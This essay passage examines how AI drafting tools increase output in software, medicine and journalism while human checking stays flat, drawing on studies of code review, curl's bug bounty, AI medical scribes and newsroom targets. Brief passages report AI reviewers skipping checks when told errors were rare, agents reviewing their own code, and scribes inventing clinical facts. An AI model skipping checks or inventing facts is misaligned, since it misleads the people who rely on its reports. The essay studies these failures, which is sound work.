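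A hypothetical team submits 40 changes a week and has 20 hours to review them, or 30 minutes per change. One change in five contains an error that the tests missed, and a reviewer needs 10 minutes on average to find it. A 30-minute review misses 5 percent of these errors, according to the search formula from the checking model. Then AI tools double the number of changes, while review hours stay the same. In the last column, each change is also twice as long, so an error takes twice as long to find.

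| | 40 changes a week | 80 changes a week | 80 changes, each twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time per change | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Escape rate | 1.0% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| Escaped errors per week | 0.4 | 3.6 | 7.6 |

Doubling the number of changes multiplies the escaped errors by nine, because there are more changes and each gets a shorter review. To keep escaped errors at 0.4 a week, the AI tools would have to cut the share of changes with an error from 20 percent to about 2 percent.

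The reviewers could keep spending 30 minutes on each change. They would then finish 40 of the 80 changes, and the backlog would grow by 40 a week until the authors slowed down. Or the authors could check their own AI drafts first. If they spent 15 minutes on each draft and found errors as easily as a reviewer does, the escape rate would return to 1 percent. This would take the authors a total of 20 hours a week, and they would get no credit for that time if they were measured by merged changes.

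### A company that doubled its output

The business-software company reached its target in the tenth month. A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

He and colleagues found no sign that engineers split changes to meet the target. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. The extra changes contained more new features and bug fixes, not just routine maintenance. Developers were active about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. These checks provide little evidence about how useful the extra code was, but they make padding an unlikely explanation. Colleagues could see every change, which may have discouraged padding.

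The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check on average.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes had tripled, people still commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment doubled. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so these figures don't directly measure time spent checking. They are consistent with a team that had twice as much to read but the same amount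 of attention to give.

Reviewers did not approve AI-written changes more readily than others. Among changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review, received 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging. The thinner reviewing seems to have come from the total volume of work.

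The company's records don't show the surge in errors that the example of the invented team would lead one to expect. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Tests and AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or human reviewers may never have caught as many errors as the example assumes. Also, a faulty change is reversed only if somebody notices the problem. He and colleagues had no data on outages, security flaws or how hard the new code will be to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall, but the records don't show whether the bugs were old or new.

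The study is better evidence about AI tools than about the target, because there was no group without a target to compare against. Output across the organisation rose by only about 10 percent after the announcement. Most of the gain came as individual developers started using AI and then used it more. He and colleagues estimate that AI had raised output about 1.5-fold by April 2026, based on their most cautious comparison, which is between developers in the same month. The target may still have prompted people to take up the tools, since many started soon after the email.

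### AI tools without a common target

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Harvard economists Chen and Stratton compare 718 firms that had no common target and adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of about 300 million pieces of work. After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, submitted changes rose by 23 percent and lines of code by 30 percent. Completed tasks and projects barely rose, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12 percent.

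Much of the extra code was held up in review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and programmers had to revise a larger share of their changes. These reviewers were like the ones in the example who refuse to hurry. Slower reviews frustrate a manager who wants more releases, but they are a sign that people were still checking. A target for merged changes puts pressure on reviewers to check less, because the quickest way to clear a backlog is to approve everything in it.

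Meta seems to have had a backlog as well. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites Meta's own figures. Over a year, changes per developer rose by 51 percent and lines per change by 106 percent, while the share of changes reviewed within a day fell. In some large groups, thousands of changes were waiting. Meta expected its staff to show AI-driven impact during part of the same period, so the effects of the tools can't be separated from the effects of the pressure to use them.

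Code reviews have also become less thorough in projects without AI agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after AI agents began submitting changes there. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agents. The decline therefore can't simply be attributed to the agents. AI may still have contributed, because the comparison developers could have used AI assistants that left no trace in the records.

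Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 changes by AI agents in popular GitHub projects and found that 61 percent received no review. In projects that had changes from both agents and people, 29 percent of the agents' changes and 35 percent of the people's went without a review. A human took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' changes and 31 percent of the people's. The content of the human comments differed more. About a quarter of those on agents' changes were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 percent on people's changes. A company that counts human comments as evidence of checking would count these instructions too.

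### Who carries the extra work in open source

In *open-source* projects, anyone can read the code and propose a change, and a small core of experienced developers decides what to accept. Many contributors are volunteers with no manager setting them targets, so these projects can help show the effects of making code easier to write, apart from the effects of targets.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined how GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, affected Microsoft's open-source projects. Copilot's 2021 preview officially supported only some programming languages, so the study compared projects in those languages with projects in others. After the preview, the least active contributors submitted 17.7 percent more changes, while core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more and made 19 percent fewer commits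 of their own. Changes needed slightly more revision before the projects accepted them. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) likewise found that core developers did about 6 percent more reviews after Copilot arrived, and that accepted changes attracted about 7 percent more comments.

The extra reviewing is modest, and Copilot in 2021 could do little more than suggest the next few lines. But work moved from occasional contributors to the core developers even without a volume target. A manager who adds a target increases the pressure already created by making code easier to write.

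Some of the harm to code quality appears only later. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but after two months this increase had disappeared. Warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults rose by 30 percent, a measure of the code's complexity rose by 41 percent, and both stayed up.

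More code produces more warnings, and a warning is not an escaped error. But complexity rose even after allowing for the faster pace of work, and projects with more warnings and complexity later slowed down. Someone who received credit for the first month's output could have moved on before the slowdown. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so many probably had nobody to do a proper review. Companies with dedicated reviewers may do better.

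DORA's annual survey from the summer of 2025 found a similar pattern across organisations in general. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the finding as higher throughput, often with less stability, meaning that more releases cause failures. A year earlier, AI use had also been associated with slower delivery, so speed had since improved but reliability had not. Yet 59 percent of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their code (TechTarget, 2025). Both could be true if each change is slightly better but there are many more changes, though the survey relies on self-reports and can't establish causation.

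These researchers found that AI tools can increase the work of checking, and that some teams respond by slowing down while others check less. It is a reasonable guess that a volume target pushes teams from slowing down to checking less, but none of the researchers varied a target to test this.

### Tests, AI reviewers and better models

Finding errors can take less human time in software than in most knowledge work, because a test, once written, runs on every later change with almost no further human effort. If better tests halved the errors that reached the invented team's reviewers, the team would let through 1.8 errors a week instead of 3.6 at 80 changes a week. Fahn and Li, whose essay describes why firms get too little checking, see testing as the sensible response to AI-written code. In their account, good teams put their effort into specifying what counts as correct and writing tests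 for it, rather than trying to read every line more carefully.

There is some sign of this. Developers in Awan's study tested slightly more after agents arrived. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, and the company responded by reworking its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Undoing a release quickly limits the harm from errors such as a broken button, but it helps little once customer data has leaked, and it doesn't reduce the number of errors that escape.

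CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing software, found in August 2026 that the share of successful runs on its customers' main code had recovered from a five-year low. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), an article in its newsletter Confident Commit, adds that unfinished work was piling up and that most teams were not releasing software any faster. The company profits from testing, but its figures at least suggest that the problem of broken code in early 2026 was not permanent.

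AI reviewers can read every change, however many there are. On the invented team, an AI reviewer that caught 60 percent of the remaining errors would reduce the number getting through each week from 3.6 to 1.4, provided the human reviewers still spent 15 minutes on each change. Fahn and Li point to evidence that people check work less carefully after an algorithm has checked it. If the human reviewers spent only 5 minutes on each change, 3.9 errors a week would get through, slightly more than without the AI reviewer.

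An AI reviewer may also repeat the mistakes of the code's author. An agent that misunderstood what the customer wanted when writing the code could misunderstand it again when reviewing it. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47 percent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. AI reviewers can also skip checks for the same reasons people do, as they did when Lijo told them that errors were rare.

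The older figures on warnings and complexity are a poor guide to how a current model would affect a project. The Copilot results come from a tool released in 2021, most of the Cursor projects adopted it before agents became its default setting, and models have improved greatly since. The business-software company's records run to April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90 percent of its changes, and they contain no sudden rise in reverts. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which programmers had no more difficulty extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. The findings on reviewers' workload should last longer, because they depend on how much code arrives.

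### Curl: paying for bug reports

The curl project shows what can happen when the people who submit work do almost none of the work of checking it. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, maintained by a small team led by Daniel Stenberg. Through the website HackerOne, the project offered a *bug bounty*, a payment to anyone who reported a real security flaw.

A bounty is a piece rate in which every report is inspected and false ones earn nothing. Safelite's piece rates worked under similar conditions, but its installers paid for their own faulty work. In an invented example, a bounty pays $500, an AI system produces a report in five minutes, and one report in a hundred identifies a real flaw. A hundred reports take a little over eight hours to produce and earn $500 on average, or $60 an hour. If maintainers need an hour to examine each report, they spend 99 hours on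 false ones for every real flaw. The sender has no reason to check reports, because checking one takes longer than producing another.

Stenberg tried to make sending such reports riskier. He asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better but not well enough, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. Its developers said the incentives had led to abuse, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

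The quality of the reports then rose sharply. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the junk had stopped by the time the project returned to HackerOne in March. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability was back to about 15 or 16 percent, according to a summary of his post on daily.dev. Asked what the project had done to improve the reports that month, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the payments may have driven away some of the worst senders while better AI systems improved everyone else's reports, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

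Better reports did not reduce the work. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that by May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In one week in April, he counted seven reports, one of which proved to be a real vulnerability. Many of the others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, which are worth knowing about but take time to assess. Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had become worried about his hours. Maintainers can dismiss an obviously invented report in minutes, but they have to investigate a long and plausible one properly, even if it turns out to be wrong.

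## Medical notes: doctors paid by volume who sign AI drafts

Doctors have an advantage over translators and code reviewers when they check an AI draft, because they took part in the conversation it describes. After each visit, a doctor writes a *clinical note* covering the patient's symptoms, any examination, the diagnosis and the plan. Other doctors rely on the note later, and insurers may ask for it to justify a bill. An *ambient scribe* is an AI system that records the visit, with the patient's consent, and drafts the note. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs the draft in the patient's electronic record (*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*). Some newer scribes also fill in orders and billing codes, according to ASPE, a policy office in the US health department.

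Usually nobody else checks the note before it enters the record. The doctor has to do it between patients or in the evening.

### Pay by the relative value unit

American insurers price most medical services in *relative value units*, or RVUs, which measure the resources a service takes. The calculation has three components, including the doctor's work and the practice's expenses (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Longer or more complex office visits have a higher billing level and count for more units. Many hospitals and medical groups pay doctors partly by the units they bill, which amounts to a piece rate that is higher for harder visits. Others set a yearly quota of units.

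Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and an AI scribe saves 16 minutes of paperwork. The doctor could spend 48 more seconds checking each note, go home 16 minutes earlier, or see one more patient. If the contract pays $50 a unit and a short visit counts for 1.5 units, both invented figures, the extra patient earns the doctor $75 and adds another note to check. A doctor on a fixed salary earns nothing for the extra visit and can use the time to check notes or rest, unless a manager fills the gap in the schedule.

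### How much time scribes save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. For two months, a third of them had access to Microsoft's AI scribe, DAX Copilot, a third to another scribe called Nabla, and a third to neither. Nabla reduced the time doctors spent on their notes by 9.5 percent compared with the group without a scribe. The reduction with DAX was 1.7 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving in those visits may have been larger.

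Doctors with either scribe also reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, which could help them check more carefully. They noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". Most were omissions or wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so those who checked less would have reported fewer.

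*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a second randomised trial, in which Afshar and colleagues studied 66 practitioners. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day with no loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

The 16 minutes in the example come from a much larger study without random assignment. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* gives their estimate of 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved about three times as much documentation time, but only 32 percent of users used it that often, according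 to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Adopters spent about as much time on records outside working hours as clinicians without a scribe.

Doctors may overestimate how much time AI drafts save them. In a pilot at one medical group, software logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that most participants said they saved several hours a week outside the clinic. The two figures don't cover quite the same work or the same people. Still, if a manager raised visit targets based on such reports, the extra visits could take more time than the doctors had saved.

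The drafts also give doctors more to check. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which documentation time fell modestly but notes got longer. In experiments reported in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), AI-generated notes contained an average of 37 factual claims, and clinicians' own notes contained 19. Clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, according to *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare. At that pace, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, with about seven seconds for each claim in a 37-claim note.

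### More visits and higher bills

The most detailed billing study, from the University of California, San Francisco, is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026). It compared 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not. Adopters' billing rose by 1.81 units a week relative to the other doctors, an increase that TechTarget puts at 5.8 percent. They saw 0.8 more patients a week and billed slightly more units per visit. At Medicare prices, the extra units were worth $3,044 a year per doctor.

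UCSF did not require adopters to see more patients, so the increase was their choice. It is small compared with the time scribes seem to save. Saving 16 minutes a day frees 80 minutes in a five-day week, while 0.8 extra visits a week, at 20 minutes each, take only 16 minutes. The two figures come from different hospitals, and many academic doctors see patients only part of the week, but most of the saved time probably went to something other than extra visits. Rotenstein and colleagues found that additional patients brought in only $167 a month per adopter. Neither study shows how much of the remaining time doctors spent checking the AI drafts.

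Employers might not leave the choice to doctors, since an AI scribe costs money and extra visits help pay for it. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout at several health systems fell from 52 to 39 percent after 30 days with a scribe. The clinicians also agreed more readily that they could fit in another patient who urgently needed to be seen. If a clinic routinely added patients, doctors would have less time and energy to check the drafts.

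An AI scribe can also raise income without adding visits. Bobby DuPre, who oversees clinical information systems for outpatient practices at FMOL Health, told the Advisory Board (2026) that burned-out clinicians often document only the minimum needed to bill, typically for a level 3 visit. A fuller AI note may show that the same visit qualified for level 4 or 5. Scribes can suggest codes doctors might have left out. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, some clinicians said the tools didn't help them see more patients but did help with coding.

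Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Visits shifted towards higher-paid codes at all six between 2018 and 2024, according to HLTH (2026), a health-technology events company. Scribes can't account for the whole shift, because most were adopted late in that period and the US rules for choosing a visit level changed in 2021. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system had $1,004 more revenue per provider each month.

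Some of the extra revenue may come from work that doctors used to do without billing. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell more accurate coding from *upcoding*, billing for more than the visit justified. Insurers did not refuse more of the adopters' claims, but an insurer that checks a bill against the note will not notice a false statement in the note that supports the bill.

Doctors paid by volume have more reason to correct some errors in an AI draft than others. If the draft omits a problem that the doctor treated, restoring it may raise the billing level. If the draft lists a test or prescription that the doctor only discussed, deleting it may lower the level. A doctor reading quickly with the bill in mind would therefore be more likely to add the missing problem than to delete the test or prescription. Researchers could look for this pattern by comparing signed notes with recordings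 of the visits, but neither Holmgren and colleagues nor Trilliant Health did so.

Afshar and colleagues' trial came closest to measuring billing and note quality together. The diagnosis codes on bills became more accurate, and note quality did not decline. That is reassuring about coding, but a diagnosis code is different from the visit level, which largely determines the price.

### What the drafts get wrong

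For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked doctors at the University of California, Davis, to assess AI drafts of their own notes. The doctors found accidental omissions in 18 percent of 356 drafts from 2024 and invented information in 11.5 percent. Another 9.3 percent included something from the conversation that was wrong or attributed to the wrong person. About two-thirds of the drafts raised no concerns, but 5.3 percent contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed.

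The software vendor also recorded how much doctors changed in 960 notes. Doctors left 15 percent of the notes unedited and changed a median of 9 percent of the words. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 2 to 69 percent. Edits, like comments on code, are a poor measure of how carefully someone checked the work. If two-thirds of drafts needed no correction, an unedited rate of 15 percent is not alarming in itself.

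An audit of newer scribes found similar problems. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products. AI models then compared the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts, and were told to reject any alleged error that they could reasonably defend. At least one error remained in 31 percent of the notes. Excluding invented names and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented, the figure was 25 percent.

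Many of the errors would look normal to someone who had not heard the conversation. One note listed the blood-pressure drug nifedipine instead of ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps. Others recorded planned tests as already done. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

The measured error rate depends heavily on the standard for what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues had the same AI model review a sample of alleged errors, it confirmed 9 percent of them under a strict instruction and 79 percent under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the notes in that sample contained an error. A hospital therefore can't conclude that one scribe is safer than another by comparing error rates from different reviewers.

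Omissions were the most common type of error in most earlier audits. They made up 54 to 86 percent of errors in four audits that Fox and colleagues cite, compared with 23 percent in their own. The difference is smaller when researchers count the share of notes with omissions, which was 15 percent for Fox and colleagues and 18 percent for Taylor and colleagues.

Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's study in which 50 doctors reviewed about 13,000 sentences from AI notes. The doctors found invented information in 1.47 percent of the note sentences and marked 3.45 percent of the transcript sentences as omissions. Transcripts are usually much longer than notes, so omissions probably outnumbered inventions by more than these percentages suggest.

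*For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. A doctor can see a wrong drug in the draft, but will notice a missing allergy only by remembering that the patient mentioned it, which becomes harder after seeing several more patients. Doctors who leave their notes until the evening to fit in more visits therefore lose some of their ability to catch omissions from memory.

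AI reviewers have the same difficulty. For a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same researchers removed facts from some notes and added or altered facts in others, then asked AI reviewers to score each faulty note and its correct version. Across eight simple designs, the reviewers scored the faulty note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

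A better method was to list every fact in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the two best versions flagged only 25 and 37 percent of the notes with an omission. Until AI reviewers improve, a hospital that relies on them to make up for hurried doctors will miss many omissions.

### Errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, tested how well doctors correct AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, rather than visit notes. Twenty primary care doctors each reviewed drafted replies to 18 simulated messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. On average, the doctors left the error in two-thirds of the faulty replies they sent. At least 13 of the 20 missed the problem in each faulty draft, and only one doctor corrected all four.

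In the checking model's terms, the draft error rate was 22 percent and the escape rate was about 15 percent. The doctors generally liked the drafts, and 90 percent called them trustworthy. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements, which weakens the claim that people find omissions harder to notice. But four faulty drafts are too few to settle the point, and a doctor can compare a reply with the patient's written message instead of remembering a conversation.

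The simulation may overstate how much doctors trust such drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in hospital pilots, doctors used few of the AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. But the simulation also lacked the pressure of a full clinic. Replies to messages often earn doctors few or no units, so a doctor paid by the unit who spends five minutes checking a reply gives up five minutes of paid visits.

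Biro and colleagues did not vary pay, and none of the trials, audits or billing studies described here links pay by volume to missed errors in AI notes. Hospitals already have some of the data needed to study this link, since their record systems log how long a doctor has a draft open and their payrolls show who is paid by volume. If a medical group moved its doctors from salary to pay by volume in stages, researchers could compare the signed notes with recordings before and after each move.

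### When a transcriptionist checked first

Before ambient scribes, many doctors dictated their notes. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text while listening to the audio, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) compared 217 notes from 2016 with the original recordings after each of these steps. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

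| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist's edit | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor's signature | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 91 percent of the significant errors, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. Some doctors seem not to have read their notes. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. These marks were still in 16 of the 217 signed notes, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant. The gaps were already marked, so a lack of skill can't explain why the doctors left them.

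With an ambient scribe, no transcriptionist corrects the draft before the doctor sees it. If doctors had caught only half of the 468 significant errors in the raw text, the signed notes would have averaged more than one each. That estimate is too pessimistic, because doctors may have skimmed the notes knowing that a professional had already corrected them. Many of the software's mistakes were also obvious, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial", though some were not, such as the heart drug verapamil for Rapamune, which prevents organ rejection.

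*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying evidence from older speech recognition directly to modern scribes, which interpret conversations as well as transcribe them. Scribes' drafts contain fewer errors than the raw dictation did, but those errors appear in well-written sentences. The comparison is more useful for understanding the people who check the drafts. Transcriptionists had the recording and no next patient waiting, while doctors had to fit the review around their other work.

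Transcription companies often paid by the line, so the transcriptionists also had an incentive to produce more. Contracts with these companies typically set a deadline for returning each note, so the transcriptionists probably worked under some time pressure. Zhou and colleagues don't report how the transcriptionists in their study were paid, so their results can't show whether pay by the line led to more errors. If they were paid by the line, the table would suggest that people paid this way can still work carefully when their whole job is to check the text against the recording.

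Some health systems have kept a human scribe alongside the AI. In a Massachusetts programme, AI drafted the notes with support from a remote scribe. Primary care clinicians finished their notes faster, did less work after hours and brought in more revenue, according to I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025). The scribe takes on some of the checking and gains nothing from an extra visit, but the health system has to pay for the scribe's time.

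### The notes doctors would have written themselves

Errors in AI drafts matter less if hurried doctors would have made more errors on their own. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 AI notes with clinicians' notes on the same appointments at one outpatient service. The AI notes scored an average of 37.1 out of 40, and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate.

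The Veterans Health Administration got the opposite result when it gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 30 raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, preferred the human notes for all five visits. The results may differ partly because these clinicians worked from recordings as part of a study, whereas the outpatient clinicians wrote their notes during ordinary practice. The study shows that clinicians can write better notes than the scribes, but it does not show whether they would do so at the end of a full clinic.

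Clinicians' notes are also far from complete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts. It found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was demanding, since a good short note leaves out much of the conversation, but the results show that it is unfair to measure AI against a perfect note.

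Volume pay was already affecting notes before scribes arrived. The clinicians DuPre described saved time by writing only enough to support a bill, which left out information. With a scribe, a longer note takes no extra time to write, but it does take longer to check. Volume pay could therefore lead to fewer omissions and more invented details in the record. Whether patients would be better off depends on which details are omitted or invented. A missing remark about sleep does little harm, but a false aspirin allergy could stop someone with a heart attack from getting the drug.

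### What a signature costs

Doctors are easier to trace than most people who check AI drafts, because each note carries the signature of the doctor responsible. Shryock (2026) writes in *Your AI scribe is saving you time* that lawyers, auditors and patients are starting to read AI-drafted notes closely. A doctor who expects to defend a note in court has a reason to read it before signing it.

That reason may be weak for any single note. Suppose, using invented figures, that visits earn a doctor $2.50 a minute, and two more minutes of checking per note would catch an error in 5 of every 100 notes. The extra checking costs $500 in lost visits per 100 notes, or $100 for each error caught. It pays only if an escaped error would cost the doctor more than $100 on average. If one escaped error in 10,000 led to a lawsuit, the doctor would have to lose more than $1 million personally in each lawsuit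 for the checking to pay. In practice, malpractice insurance normally covers most of what a doctor owes, and most errors in notes never lead to a claim. Doctors who dread a lawsuit, or who worry about their patients, will check more than this calculation implies.

Liability also can't give doctors more time or make errors easier to see. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that AI scribes make mistakes that are hard to detect. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that clinicians are responsible for the final text but often lack the time and training to fact-check it. There is also no established standard for recording how an AI note was produced, so it may be hard to show later whether the doctor or the scribe introduced an error.

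Patients may be a more useful check than lawyers. Many can now read their notes online, and they know their own allergies, drugs and family history. A patient who finds a false statement can report it within days, before it leads to an injury or a lawsuit. But patients can't catch errors if they don't understand the medical language or never open the note.

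## Journalism: story targets and errors found by readers

Failures in journalism are easier to document than those in translation or medicine because thousands of people read a newspaper, and some of them know the subject, whereas a patient may never open a doctor's note. In May 2025, readers took about two days to expose a newspaper's list of summer novels, most of which did not exist. But readers catch some kinds of error far more often than others, so a publisher that counts only its corrections misses the errors that readers don't catch.

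### How volume enters news work

Most staff reporters earn a salary, so the pressure to produce more comes through story targets and traffic figures. Tobitt (2023), in *Why Reach journalists are being asked to write up to eight articles*, quotes an email from the editor of Birmingham Live, a local news site owned by the British publisher Reach. The editor suggested that journalists file at least eight stories a day unless they were out of the office gathering news. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves an hour to find, write and check each story. The suggested target still applies to reporters who stay at their desks to check a figure.

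Another Reach email gave unstable traffic from Google and Facebook as one reason for the concern about article numbers. A site that earns advertising money from each visit can make up for fewer readers per article by publishing more articles. Traffic targets also reward an article before anyone has had much time to find fault with it, because news usually gets most of its visits soon after publication.

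Freelancers commonly earn a fee per article, which is a piece rate. If an article pays $200, a writer who spends ten hours on interviews and writing earns $20 an hour, while someone who has an AI system invent the interviews and finishes in an hour earns $200 an hour. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases, reports that the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under the name of an author who did not exist. Its staff became suspicious only when the invoice came in a different name. The magazine Wired had caught a supposed freelancer, Margaux Blanchard, in the same way a year earlier.

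Newspapers also buy finished pages from syndicators, companies that sell the same material to many papers. Sharing the cost keeps the price low, but each buyer may assume someone else has checked the contents.

### What publishers expect of AI-assisted reporters

Publishers seldom announce how many stories they want from people who work with AI drafts, so most of the evidence comes from executives' remarks and accounts by staff. Newsquest, a British regional publisher, employs "AI-assisted reporters", who use an in-house tool to draft routine stories from material such as press releases and planning applications. Press Gazette, a trade publication, counted seven of them in 2023 and 36 by 2025. Newsquest's chief executive said that one of them, at the Hexham Courant, "could pretty much hold the fort for the week filling the paper" while a colleague covered the felling of a famous tree.

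Filling most of a weekly paper is a lot to expect of one person, though it isn't a formal quota. LOCALiQ, Newsquest's marketing business, promises that editors and journalists verify every story, but how well they can do that depends on how long they have for each one.

McClatchy, an American chain of about 30 newspapers, has been more open about wanting volume. Its "content scaling agent", built on Anthropic's Claude, turns a reporter's published story into summaries, video scripts and versions for up to five target audiences. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* reports that Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, told a staff meeting in March 2026, "We need more stories and we need more inventory." He added that journalists who were "defiant" about the tool would fall behind.

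The company has also written AI use into job descriptions and performance reviews, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, which draws on a recording of another staff meeting. Executives there said that revenue had fallen by $34 million in a year and that the sites had missed their page-view targets. Several journalists complained that checking and correcting the tool's output added to their existing work.

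If comparing one version of a story with the original takes ten minutes (a figure invented for illustration), five versions add 50 minutes of checking after the reporter has finished the story. In 2024, WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, described a Reach tool called Guten that adapted one story into 15 versions. Checking those at the same pace would take two and a half hours.

McClatchy editors can generate new versions of a story, and executives wanted the original reporter's name on them where the union contract allowed it, partly to show Google that the work came from real reporting. If a version contains an invented fact, readers will blame the named reporter, who therefore has a good reason to check each version but may not control how many are made.

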